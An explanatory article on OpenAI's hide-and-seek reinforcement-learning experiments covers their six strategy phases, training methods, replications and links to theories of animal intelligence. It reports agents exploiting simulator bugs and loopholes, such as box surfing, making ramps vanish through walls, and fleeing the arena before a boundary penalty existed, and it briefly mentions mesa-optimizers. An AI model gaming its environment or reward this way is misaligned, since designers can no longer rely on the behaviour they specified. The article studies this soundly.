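# Tool use in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments: did the opponents or the physical world drive it?

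## Why is hide-and-seek called a mixed case?

In 2019, OpenAI published a set of computer simulations of hide-and-seek. Two small teams of simulated players, called agents, met in an arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders tried to stay out of sight, and seekers tried to keep them in view. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six phases of strategy and counter-strategy over several hundred million games. The agents began by running and chasing. Later the hiders built shelters out of boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders put the ramps out of use. The researchers had expected the series to end there, but the seekers found a way to ride across the arena on top of a box, and the hiders then found a defense against that. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had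 not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

Hide-and-seek is called a mixed case because players must both master a physical world and outwit other players, two pressures that researchers who study animal intelligence usually treat separately.

### Two explanations of animal intelligence

Biologists who ask why some species became better than others at learning and reasoning have mostly given one of two answers, usually called the ecological and the social intelligence hypotheses. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, the introduction to a 2025 journal issue, uses these names too.

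In the ecological account, the demands come from the non-social world. An animal that lives on fruit has to keep track of where and when the fruit ripens, and one with a large home range has to find its way around. *Why big brains?* (2021) lists diet and home range among these demands, and *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) adds climate, parasites and predators. Handling objects is also an ecological demand, because animals mostly do it to get at food. Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues found in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (2016) that primates that extract hidden food or use tools handle objects in particularly complex ways.

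Bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil, for example, use tools for a task that is difficult even without a rival. A capuchin sets a palm nut on an anvil and strikes it with a stone until it breaks. *Nut-cracking success and efficiency in two wild capuchin monkey populations* (Falótico, Macedo and colleagues, 2024) reports camera-trap footage from two national parks, in which adults opened 81% of the softer nuts but a little over a third of those that took more than four times the force to break. The monkeys also match the stone to the nut. *Wild capuchin monkeys adjust stone tools according to changing nut properties* (Luncz, Falótico and colleagues, 2016) reports that capuchins used larger stones on fresh cashew nuts than on riper ones, although the fresh nuts are easier to crack. The larger stone may keep them clear of a caustic substance in the fresh nut.

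According to the social account, the hard problems come from other members of the group. Humphrey's *The social function of intellect* (1976) gave an early and influential version. Humphrey thought that most practical problems apes meet in the wild require knowledge more than reasoning. For example, a chimpanzee learns to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying an older animal. A companion is harder to deal with than a termite mound because a companion reacts. Each move may draw several different replies, so the animal has to look ahead through branching possibilities, as in chess. Since the rivals belong to the same breeding population, any inherited gain in outwitting them spreads and later generations face cleverer rivals, a process Humphrey called a ratchet.

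Ravens face the kind of problem Humphrey had in mind, because they hide food and other ravens steal it. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, gave single ravens food to hide while a loudspeaker in the next room played the sounds of another raven. When a peephole between the rooms was open, the birds finished hiding their food sooner, and went back less often to improve the hiding place, than when both windows and peepholes were shut. They behaved much as they did when a real rival could watch them through a window. The study tested only nine birds, all hand-raised. As a group they did not choose spots outside the peephole's field of view, so their grasp of what a rival can see has limits. But they were dealing with another bird's line of sight, which is also the hiders' problem in OpenAI's game.

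Both examples mix social and physical pressures. The raven is protecting food, and nut-cracking is partly a local tradition that young capuchins grow up with. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, argue that many of the competing hypotheses may be complementary and point out that virtually all the evidence is correlational. Researchers can't make a lineage of monkeys evolve again without companions, but they can remove the opponents or the ramps from a simulation and run the training again. That is the main reason they could learn something about the older dispute from a computer game of hide-and-seek.

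It is less clear how much we could learn from the experiment. Bowen Baker, the first author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," though he noted some analogous patterns. In the same article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work imitates the way evolution fits a creature to one niche or the ability of higher animals to solve new problems on the spot. Humphrey was trying to explain that problem-solving ability, but a sequence of ever better hide-and-seek strategies seems closer to adaptation to one niche.

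### How agents learn from a score and from each other

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. A chess program trained this way can start with random moves and, after enough games, learn to protect its king with its other pieces without being told why the king needs protecting.

The score is called the *reward*. In hide-and-seek, once the seekers are free to move, each hider receives +1 at every step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite.

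Training changes the *policy*, the function that turns an agent's observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, in effect a very long formula, and OpenAI's standard model had 1.6 million adjustable numbers. For instance, given the position of a box in front of a hider, the network outputs probabilities for pushing forward, turning, grabbing the box or locking it in place. "The hiders learned to build shelters" is shorthand for many small adjustments to those numbers.

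A reward doesn't show an agent how to earn it. An agent acting almost at random will almost never drag a ramp to a wall, climb it and drop down on the far side, so training has nothing to reinforce. For this reason, Baker and colleagues call the discovery of tool use a difficult exploration problem. One remedy is a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks, usually from easy to hard, that makes a skill learnable. A designer who wanted agents to learn climbing could start with the ramp against the wall, then move it a meter away, then across the room. But someone has to devise the sequence, and the agent stops learning when it ends.

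*Self-play*, in which agents train against copies of themselves that are also learning, avoids some of this because the opponent is neither too strong to beat nor too weak to learn from. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way, and after more than a million games its moves rivaled those of the best human players.

When self-play works well, learning agents create a curriculum for one another by changing their behavior. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this an *autocurriculum* in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a manifesto from the AI company DeepMind. Their example begins with one person placing black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. That person soon finds the best arrangement and has nothing more to learn. Adding a second person who places a white stone after each black one turns the exercise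 into Go, which has occupied people for millennia, because every good idea either player has changes the problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues count Humphrey's ratchet among the autocurricula.

They also warn that an autocurriculum need not produce increasingly complex behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that favors rock gives an advantage to paper, then to scissors, then to rock again, so the players keep adapting without accumulating new skills. Old strategies can also return in richer games if the learners forget how to beat them, which is why designers often have agents play against a range of earlier versions as well as the latest one. Having a learning opponent therefore does not determine whether behavior will become more complex. Go and rock-paper-scissors both have opponents and almost no physical world, but Go has an enormous number of possible strategies, compared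 with three moves in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why neither account fits alone

The reward in hide-and-seek is almost purely social. Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, an agent's score depends entirely on who can see whom. The standard game has no food and gives no points for moving a box. The ramps were in the arena from the first game, but climbing into a shelter could help seekers only once the hiders had started building shelters. Baker and colleagues draw the strong conclusion from this that the strategies are "solely a result of the autocurriculum induced by multi-agent competition."

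The word "solely" is hard to accept because every advance in the game works through boxes, ramps or walls. Even in the opening phase of running and chasing, hiders slipped behind walls and movable objects to block the seekers' view. Box surfing is the plainest case. The simulator lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is touching the floor, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it takes the box with it. The opponents gave the seekers a reason to find this quirk, but competition could not have produced the strategy if the simulator had not already allowed it. Two other remarks in the same paper also give the physical world a larger part than "solely" allows. One refers to growth from self-play "in sufficiently complex environments," and the other is an expectation that this particular arena will not yield more than the six phases.

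The case sits awkwardly with Humphrey's division as well. Humphrey put tools on the practical side of life, as something an animal could pick up by habit and imitation, and put plot and counter-plot on the side that demands real intelligence. In hide-and-seek the tool use came out of the plot and counter-plot. (Whether an opponent in a game is "social" in the biologists' sense is open to dispute, since a seeker could pass for a predator as easily as for a rival.)

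The physical side also sets the experiment apart from earlier work in AI. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was skeptical of the experiment's usefulness, asked in Quanta Magazine whether the result should surprise anyone after programs had beaten skilled humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. He also saw no groundbreaking methods in it, which seems fair, because self-play and reinforcement learning were both well established by 2019. Igor Mordatch, a member of the hide-and-seek team, replied that these agents had gone beyond learning to win and had taught themselves to make their own tools. If Mordatch is right about what was new, it came from setting a familiar kind of contest in a world with movable objects.

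### The question

Would the same growth in behavior have occurred with the opponents but a poorer world, or with the world but no opponents?

Humphrey's essay describes an example of each condition. One is Robinson Crusoe's island before Friday arrives, where there are many technical problems but no other people. The other is a laboratory in Cambridgeshire, where groups of eight or nine monkeys lived in cages with almost nothing to handle or explore. Humphrey worried at first about what such a barren place would do to the monkeys' minds. After watching them pester, fight, groom and maneuver around one another, Humphrey decided that they were in no danger because they had each other to explore. Humphrey suspected that rivals in a poor environment would do more for the intellect than a rich environment without rivals, but this was a hunch based on observation and had not been tested in an experiment.

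Several terms in the question need defining before anyone can test it on simulated agents. "Growth" has to mean the appearance of new strategies that answer earlier ones. A rising score can't measure it, because one team's gain is the other's loss, and the score can stay flat whether both teams are improving or neither is. "The same growth" is stricter, because it must include tool use. Agents in a bare arena might develop ever subtler chasing and dodging, much as Go players develop ever subtler play on a bare board, and that would be growth without tool use. A "poorer world" might have fewer objects, no walls, or less variety from one game to the next. "No opponents" can mean an empty arena or an arena with opponents that have stopped learning. The difference matters because opponents supply the reward and, by learning, keep changing what earns it.

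Another possibility is that removing either the opponents or the physical world would stop the growth in tool use. Asking which one drove it would then be a little like asking whether a field's length or its width is responsible for its area.

Whether opponents or the physical world drove the tool use bears on which training conditions might produce networks that plan, because on Humphrey's view an opponent who responds makes planning worthwhile far more than a physical problem, such as cracking a nut, does. Networks that plan include what AI safety researchers call mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that serve some objective.

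## How does the game work, and how were the agents trained?

### The arena

The game takes place in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. Baker and colleagues put one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and some walls in a flat arena. Agents can move the boxes and ramps but not the walls. Every game has a new arrangement, and this variety affected how many of the six phases appeared.

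Each agent is a sphere that can move, grab an object and lock an object in the same step. It moves by applying a force in the horizontal plane and turns by applying a torque. Grabbing fastens the agent to the nearest object until it lets go. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

Seekers can't unlock objects that hiders have locked, so a locked box works like a wall, and a locked ramp is hard for the seekers to use unless it already stands in the right place. If seekers could unlock anything, they could pull a shelter apart box by box and would have little reason to climb into it. The hiders also get a head start, because the seekers can't move during the preparation phase, the first 40% of each game. So although boxes don't directly affect the score, the rules make a well-placed one very useful.

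Each agent receives a list of numbers rather than pictures. The list gives its own position and velocity, and those of the boxes, ramps and other agents it can currently see. An agent can see only what lies within a 135-degree cone in front of it with nothing blocking the view, and the program blanks out the data for everything else. Each agent also has 30 range sensors, spaced evenly around it, that measure the distance to the nearest surface. This setup spares the agents some of the work an animal has to do, such as learning to pick out a ramp from its background.

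### The score

A game lasts 240 steps, of which the first 96 are for preparation, without scoring. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gains a point and every seeker loses one if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight. If a seeker can see any hider, the points are reversed. For example, if the hiders all stay out of sight for 100 steps and at least one is seen in each of the other 44, each hider ends with 100 − 44 = +56 points and each seeker with −56.

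Teammates share the same reward, so the hiders lose a point at each step whether the seekers can see one of them or all three. Two hiders who are fully sheltered still lose that point while their teammate stands outside in view, which gives them a reason to let the third hider in before they close the last gap. Agents therefore compete only with the other team, and gain nothing by hiding better than their teammates.

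The only other term in the score is a 10-point penalty for an agent that strays too far outside the play area. Turning a step in view into a step out of view is worth two points, so the penalty cancels out five such steps. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, report that in early builds without a boundary, hiders grabbed a movable object and ran away with it forever. This was such an effective way to hide that, had it stayed available, the hiders might never have had a reason to build anything. The shelters therefore depend in part on a boundary that is enforced only through the score.

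### From observation to action

Hiders and seekers all run the same policy network, but each agent acts only on its own observations and memory. Because one network plays both sides, its input has to include the agent's team. Baker and colleagues also tried giving every agent a separate network. Those agents went through all six phases too, but they needed more games, presumably because a shared network learns from every agent's experience.

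The number of boxes changes from game to game and their order in the list means nothing, so the researchers used *attention* rather than a network with a fixed slot for each box. Attention is the mechanism at the core of the transformer networks behind modern language models. A small network first turns each object into a string of numbers. The attention layer then compares every visible object with every other and adds to each string information from the objects most relevant to it. The string for a ramp might reflect that a wall stands right beside it, which makes the ramp useful. Language models apply attention along a text, but here, as OpenAI explains, it runs over objects instead of over time. Finally, the network averages the strings into a summary of the same length whether there are three boxes or nine.

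The summary goes into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries some numbers over from one step to the next. The agents need this memory because their input excludes anything outside their cone of vision. When a hider turns its back on a ramp, only the LSTM can retain information about where the ramp was. The network's final layer outputs action probabilities, and the program draws the agent's action from them.

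### How games change the policy

During training, many processors run games with the current policy and record what each agent observed, did and scored. Other machines use these records to adjust the policy, and the next games use the adjusted version. OpenAI had already used the same software and algorithms for OpenAI Five, its team of AI Dota 2 players, and for Dactyl, a robot hand.

The raw score doesn't show which actions were good. A hider that finishes on +56 has acted 240 times, and some of those actions probably did harm. A second network, the *critic*, helps to sort them out by predicting, from the situation at each step, how many more points the agent will collect. An action's *advantage* is positive if the agent then does better than the critic predicted, and negative if it does worse.

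The policy should then take actions with a positive advantage more often and the others less often. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, does this in small steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined the quantity to maximize as

$$L(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}_t\,\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar{\rho}_t A_t\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the policy, $A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$, and the mean runs over the recorded steps. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability the new policy gives the action divided by the probability the old policy gave it during the game. $\bar{\rho}_t$ is the same ratio after clipping, which replaces any value above $1+\epsilon$ or below $1-\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. Baker and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For each action, the formula multiplies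 the advantage by the probability ratio, once with the ratio kept within 20% of 1 and once without that limit, and keeps the lower result.

Suppose the old policy had a seeker grab a ramp with probability 0.10, and the advantage was +2. A new policy that grabs with probability 0.12 has a ratio of 1.2, which contributes 2.4. Raising the probability to 0.15 would contribute 3 without the cap, but the capped term stays at 2.4 and the minimum selects it, so this piece of experience gives no reason to go past 0.12. Now suppose the advantage was −2, and other data has already raised the probability to 0.15. The capped term is −2.4 and the uncapped one is −3, so the minimum selects the uncapped term, and this experience still pushes the probability down at full strength. The cap therefore limits the gain from a change but not the loss.

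Limiting each policy change matters because PPO reuses the same records several times, and they fit the policy less well after each update. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. Training with the cap at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training without it averaged −0.39, mostly because of one task in which the robot ended up far worse than random. Small steps also matter in self-play because a sudden change in the shared policy would change every agent's opponents. PPO was not specific to hide-and-seek, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as a starting point for training language models.

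### Why the critic sees everything

The preparation phase makes the critic unusually important. A hider that drags a box into a doorway at the very start earns nothing for it until at least 96 steps later. The agents' advantage estimate adds up a series of small surprises:

$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

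$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at that step, so each $\delta$ is roughly the reward just received plus the change in the prediction. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ make later $\delta$ terms count for less. Baker and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.998 and $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a reward 96 steps away enters the sum directly with a weight of about 0.006. Almost all the credit for early building therefore has to come through the critic, which must learn to predict a high value for a half-built shelter before anyone has scored.

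To make the critic's predictions easier, Baker and colleagues gave it the full state of the game during training, including everything hidden from the agent it was evaluating. Suppose a hider is behind a box and a seeker is coming around the far side. A critic limited to the hider's view would keep predicting safety. When the seeker appeared, the hider's most recent actions would be blamed for the sudden loss, even if they were sensible. A critic with the full state would have lowered its prediction as the seeker approached. The agents never receive this extra information, and they don't need the critic after training.

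Giving the critic more information than the players is common. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) describes a simulator that offers this as a built-in setting. The simulator is for a different kind of hide-and-seek, aimed at problems such as search and rescue. But OpenAI's agents depended heavily on the critic's extra information. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent could see, progress stopped at phase 3, where the seekers used ramps but the hiders had not yet learned to keep ramps away from them.

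### How much training it took

With the standard settings, the agents reached phase 4, the defense against ramps, after 132.3 million games of 240 steps each. Those 31.7 billion steps took 34 hours, at about 260,000 steps per second. By 2019 standards, the amount of experience was far more remarkable than the size of the network, which had 1.6 million parameters.

The agents needed not only a large total amount of experience but also large batches, a batch being the experience used for a single adjustment of the policy. Baker and colleagues' standard batch was 64,000 chunks, each made up of ten consecutive steps from one agent's game. With 32,000 chunks, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach phase 4, but took longer in real time. OpenAI reports that with 16,000 or 8,000 they did not reach it "in the allotted number of episodes," so a longer run might have succeeded.

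A likely reason is noise. Each adjustment follows an average over the batch, and useful events are rare at first. Suppose one chunk in 50,000 shows a hider locking a ramp and benefiting from it. A batch of 64,000 chunks would contain at least one such chunk about 70% of the time, and a batch of 8,000 only about 15% of the time. Between batches that contain one, adjustments based on other events could undo what little the policy had learned about ramps.

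Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, faced the same requirement when they repeated the experiment with their own training software. They kept OpenAI's policy network and its arena and PPO settings, and their agents went through the same strategies as far as ramp defense, up to five times faster than OpenAI's had. The other training systems they tried couldn't handle batches of 320,000 steps (OpenAI's 32,000 chunks) and didn't reproduce the result. For batches of that size, the Tsinghua-led team needed four high-end graphics processors to adjust the policy and, in one version, 1,920 worker programs to play the games. OpenAI never disclosed how much hardware it had used. The replication is good evidence that the early phases weren't a fluke of OpenAI's software, although it isn't fully independent, because Yi Wu co-wrote both papers.

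Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the play area. On the same hardware, the agents then took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Doubling the hardware and the batch size halved the training time in one version of the system, making up the delay, but made little difference in the other.

Less well-equipped attempts are harder to interpret. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, report only running, chasing and fort building. But their agents could also fly, which makes a ramp much less useful. Some researchers have simplified the problem instead. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes 80-step games with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, in which every agent can observe everything. In *Variational Automatic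 Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), training on ramp use begins with the ramp already against the wall and the seeker near it. Success in these versions doesn't show that the same learner would have discovered how to use ramps in the full game.

Simulating the games has since become much faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the environment to run at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 31.7 billion steps would take less than five hours, not counting the time needed to train the networks.

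### The learner as a third factor

Changing either the batch size or the information given to the critic determined whether the hiders learned to deal with ramps. Both are part of the learning method rather than the arena or the rules, so an explanation of why the strategies developed must include the learning method as well as the physical world and the opponents.

In self-play, the learning method also produces the opponents, so the two factors can't be cleanly separated. When hiders train on small batches, so do the seekers they face. If those seekers are slow to master ramps, the hiders have little reason to lock ramps away, and it is hard to tell whether the hiders failed to learn the defense or never needed it. One way to find out would be to weaken only one team's training.

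*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learner with a pretrained AI model, in a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. The model saw rendered images instead of lists of positions, and it acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the agents wrote down lessons for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within about 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within about 50). The 2019 agents needed roughly 25 million games to reach the first stage and 100 million to reach the second.

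Chi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the ratio of those numbers as a measure of efficiency. Their model had already learned a lot about ramps and walls from human data, whereas OpenAI's agents started with random numbers. The new agents mainly had to work out how to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar place. Still, the comparison shows that we can learn little about the effect of the world or the opponents alone from the number of games. One learner may need competition to discover ramp use at all, while another may need it only as a reason to use a ramp.

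This affects how to interpret any experiment that removes the walls or the opponents. If the agents then get no further than building shelters, more advanced strategies may be useless under the new conditions, or training may have failed to find them. OpenAI's small-batch runs stalled before phase 4 even though ramp defense was possible and useful in that world, so anyone who had seen only those runs could easily have blamed the arena.

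## What did the agents learn in each of the six phases?

In the first phase, both teams learned to move with some purpose. After that, they took turns finding new strategies. The dates below count games from the start of training, and most are round numbers from Baker and colleagues.

### Chasing and fort building

At first the agents scurried about "like confused toddlers," as Quanta Magazine put it. The seekers then learned to follow any hider they could see, and the hiders learned to run away. Running is a weak defense because seekers can move in all the ways hiders can, and all the hiders lose their points if one is too slow.

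After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts. While the seekers were still frozen in the preparation phase, the hiders dragged boxes together or against a wall and locked them in place. If there was a room nearby, they pushed boxes into its doorways. Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), which drew on interviews with the researchers, reports that hiders in more complex arenas built sturdier forts out of elongated boxes. Each long box works as a wall, so a few can enclose a space in the middle of an open floor.

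Hiders have to move a box into place and then lock it. Locking it too early leaves a gap, and a seeker can drag away a box that isn't locked. Once the fort is closed, a seeker that has only learned to chase can't reach the hiders.

### Ramp use and ramp defense

After another 75 million games, at roughly 100 million in total, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort, run up it and drop in through the open top. They need the ramp to gain height because agents can push themselves only horizontally and can't jump. Once a seeker is inside, the fort puts the hiders at a disadvantage because its walls keep them in the seeker's view.

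The hiders responded within about 10 million games. In the preparation phase, they first dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they meant to build, and locked them there. Then they built the fort. In the replication by Mei and colleagues, the hiders also locked all the ramps before building.

The hiders found a different defense in the quadrant world, a smaller arena with a single room in one corner and a ramp that nobody can lock. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) reports that in an enlarged version of this arena, the hiders dragged the ramp into the room and blocked the doors with boxes, so the seekers could reach neither the hiders nor the ramp. Kanitscheider had also worked on the original experiments.

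In an early build of the game, the hiders found an even better defense. If they pushed a ramp against the walls at a corner, it would pass through the walls and disappear. Yi Wu, one of the researchers, told Synced that the team watched the agents for such oddities and tried to fix the physics. If the team had left this bug in, the hiders could have got rid of the ramps for good, and box surfing, which needs a ramp, would probably never have appeared. The sequence of six phases therefore depends a little on which quirks the researchers chose to fix.

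### Box surfing

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defense to be the last phase. Ramps seemed to be the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall, and the hiders were now locking them where seekers couldn't use them. None of the first four phases had surprised the team, according to Quanta Magazine.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to get into the fort despite the locked ramps. A seeker drags a loose box to a locked ramp at the edge of the play area. It climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it and pushes itself toward the fort, and the box slides along beneath it. At the fort, the seeker can look over the walls or drop inside. This works because locking a ramp stops seekers from moving it but not from climbing it.

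This would not work with a real box. Someone who stands on a box and tries to pull it forward also pushes it backward equally hard with their feet, so the forces cancel and the box doesn't move. To move, they would have to push against something else, such as the floor.

In the simulator, an agent moves as if an invisible hand were pushing it, on the ground or off it, and nothing receives an equal push in the opposite direction. When an agent grabs an object, the program checks that the object is close enough but not whether the agent is standing on it. Agent and box then move as one body:

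$$(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,a = F - f$$

Here $F$ is the agent's push, $f$ is the friction between the box and the floor, the two $m$ terms are the masses, and $a$ is the resulting acceleration. If $F$ is larger than $f$, the box starts to slide. For a real rider, $F$ would be a force between the rider and the box, so it would cancel out of the equation and nothing would start the box moving.

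Both simplifications are harmless while agents stay on the floor, which may be why nobody foresaw what the two together would allow. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was "definitely surprised."

Surfing took about 270 million games to appear after ramp defense, more than twice as long as all the earlier phases combined. A likely reason is that it requires several actions in a row and only the last one earns a reward. Dragging a box to the edge of the arena takes a seeker away from the hiders, and standing on a box far from the fort rarely earns a reward. The seekers already knew how to climb ramps, but they had to complete the rest of the sequence by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

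### Surf defense and teamwork

The hiders responded by learning to lock every unused box before building the fort. A locked box doesn't slide, so a seeker that climbs onto one and grabs it stays in place. Quanta Magazine dates this final phase to 458 million games.

Surf defense is simple in principle but takes a lot of work. The largest arenas have nine boxes and two ramps, and the preparation phase lasts 96 steps, so a lone hider would have fewer than nine steps to reach and lock each object. Baker and colleagues observed that the hiders' score kept falling even after the hiders discovered surf defense, and thought this was likely because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

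With the same number of boxes in the arena, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These figures are weak evidence of cooperation, although Baker and colleagues offer them as evidence of it, because hiders that ignored each other could come close to the same numbers. Suppose a lone hider locks 75% of the boxes, and each extra hider locks a random 75% regardless of what its teammates do. Two hiders would then lock about 94%, which is 25% more than one, and three would lock about 98%, which is 31% more.

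The hiders' behavior during games is more convincing. They often carried boxes to separate building sites, and they sometimes passed boxes to each other, which is hard to explain if each agent was only doing its own job. All the hiders run the same network, so none had been assigned to the ramps or the walls. Any division of labor had to come from differences in what each hider could see and remember. For example, the hider that starts closest to a ramp might deal with it.

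### How the researchers told the phases apart

The hiders' score alone would not have been enough to identify the phases, because the same score can come up several times with completely different behavior behind it. In the quadrant world, as Kanitscheider and Edwards describe, the hiders' reward falls as the seekers learn to chase, rises with the first barricades, falls when the seekers start using ramps and rises again with ramp defense. A team can also learn something useful and still do worse, as happened when the score fell after surf defense.

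In three independent training runs, Baker and colleagues recorded the farthest that any box or ramp moved and how many of each the agents locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. When fort building began, for instance, the hiders moved and locked many more boxes during preparation.

Seekers can't move during preparation, so measuring that period separately isolates what the hiders do to objects. Kanitscheider and Edwards used this to detect two of the six phases from the ramp's movement alone. When seekers learn to use the ramp, its average movement over the game rises because they have to drag it to wherever the hiders are. Its movement during preparation also rises once hiders learn to keep it from the seekers. Mei and colleagues counted the ramps locked during preparation, which wouldn't work in the quadrant world, where ramps don't lock.

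The researchers had to watch the games to know what a change in these statistics meant. OpenAI points out that the distance an object has moved doesn't show which way it went. A ramp that ends up five meters away could be leaning against the fort or standing unused at the edge of the arena. The changes in behavior were large but gradual, so the boundaries between phases are judgments.

The evidence is also weaker for the last two phases, because it comes mainly from the three original runs. Agents learned ramp defense in Mei and colleagues' replication and in two later studies of the quadrant world, but none of the three studies reported surfing.

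### How exact are the dates?

The figures for the first four phases add up to 110 million games: 25 million before the forts, 75 million more before ramp use and 10 million more before ramp defense. But in the test of different batch sizes, the standard model took 132.3 million games to reach ramp defense. These totals could both be right. The first is a sum of round numbers and seems to describe when the hiders began to defend against ramps. The second may describe when the defense had become well established, or it may come from a slower run. Baker and colleagues don't say how well the hiders had to perform to count as having reached the phase, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

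Other figures for the experiment differ by similar amounts:

- Surfing began after 380 million games according to the paper, and after almost 390 million according to Quanta Magazine.
- Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, put the whole progression at 115 billion steps, or about 479 million games, which is 21 million more than Quanta's date for surf defense. (They also count seven phases instead of six.)
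- Synced reports that training as far as surf defense took three to four days on 16 graphics processors and 4,000 ordinary ones. At the speed of the batch-size test, 458 million games would have taken nearly five days. Synced's report also supplies the hardware figures that Mei and colleagues, working from the paper, believed OpenAI had never revealed.

These figures depend on the training method. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, agents went through the first four phases in the quadrant world with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. The program saved situations from earlier games and started many new games from them. It favored situations where the predicted score was changing quickly or where the two sides' predictions disagreed. While the hiders were learning to build, these situations often had a hider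 already close to a box, so the hiders could practice building without having to find a box first.

Luck also affects which phases a run reaches. Kanitscheider and Edwards trained agents at least eight times under each set of conditions in their enlarged quadrant world. With objects placed at random, 60% of the runs reached ramp use and only 25% reached ramp defense. The timing of each phase in the original experiments is therefore a rough guide to how hard that strategy was for one learning method to find.

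### What each phase depended on

To develop each new strategy, the agents needed a reason to abandon the old one and an *affordance*, which is an action that the physical world makes possible, such as using a ramp to climb a wall. The table lists both for each phase.

| Phase | Change in the opponent that made the old strategy fail | Affordance that made the new strategy possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing (both teams) | Seekers began to pursue, so wandering at random no longer kept hiders safe; hiders began to flee, so seekers had to follow | Agents can move and turn, and walls block the view |
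| 2. Fort building (hiders) | Seekers became good at chasing | Hiders can drag boxes and lock them so that seekers can't move them |
| 3. Ramp use (seekers) | Hiders shut themselves in | Agents can move ramps and climb them, and forts are open at the top |
| 4. Ramp defense (hiders) | Seekers climbed into the forts | Hiders can drag ramps away and lock them |
| 5. Box surfing (seekers) | Hiders locked the ramps far from the fort | A locked ramp still has a usable slope, and an agent on top of a box can push itself and the box along |
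| 6. Surf defense (hiders) | Seekers rode loose boxes to the fort | Hiders can lock boxes they don't need, and a locked box won't slide |

Everything in the right-hand column was there from the first game, so changes in the opponents' behavior explain why each affordance became valuable when it did, but not how long the agents took to respond. The seekers took 75 million games to find a way into the forts and about 270 million to find a way around the locked ramps. The hiders took only about 10 million games to respond to ramp use and between 70 and 80 million to respond to surfing. One reason may be that the hiders had been dragging and locking boxes since they built their first forts, and now had to do the same to ramps and later to more boxes. The seekers had to find new sequences of actions. Competition created each problem, but the time agents took to solve it depended largely on how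 hard the physical solution was to discover.

### Which phases would disappear without ramps, locks or the odd physics?

One way to check the table is to imagine the game with one affordance missing. What follows is inferred from the rules, not from an experiment.

Without ramps, the last four phases could not occur in anything like their known form. Seekers could not climb into a fort, and hiders would have no ramps to guard. Seekers also could not surf on boxes, which are too high to get onto without a ramp, so hiders would have no reason to lock spare boxes. The hiders would still learn to build forts, and the sequence would probably stop there, with the seekers shut out.

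If nobody could lock anything, seekers could often drag a fort apart instead of climbing in, although hiders might try to hold the boxes in place from the inside. Surfing would still be physically possible, but seekers would have little reason to do it because they could drag the ramp back to the fort. Surf defense would disappear because it consists of locking boxes.

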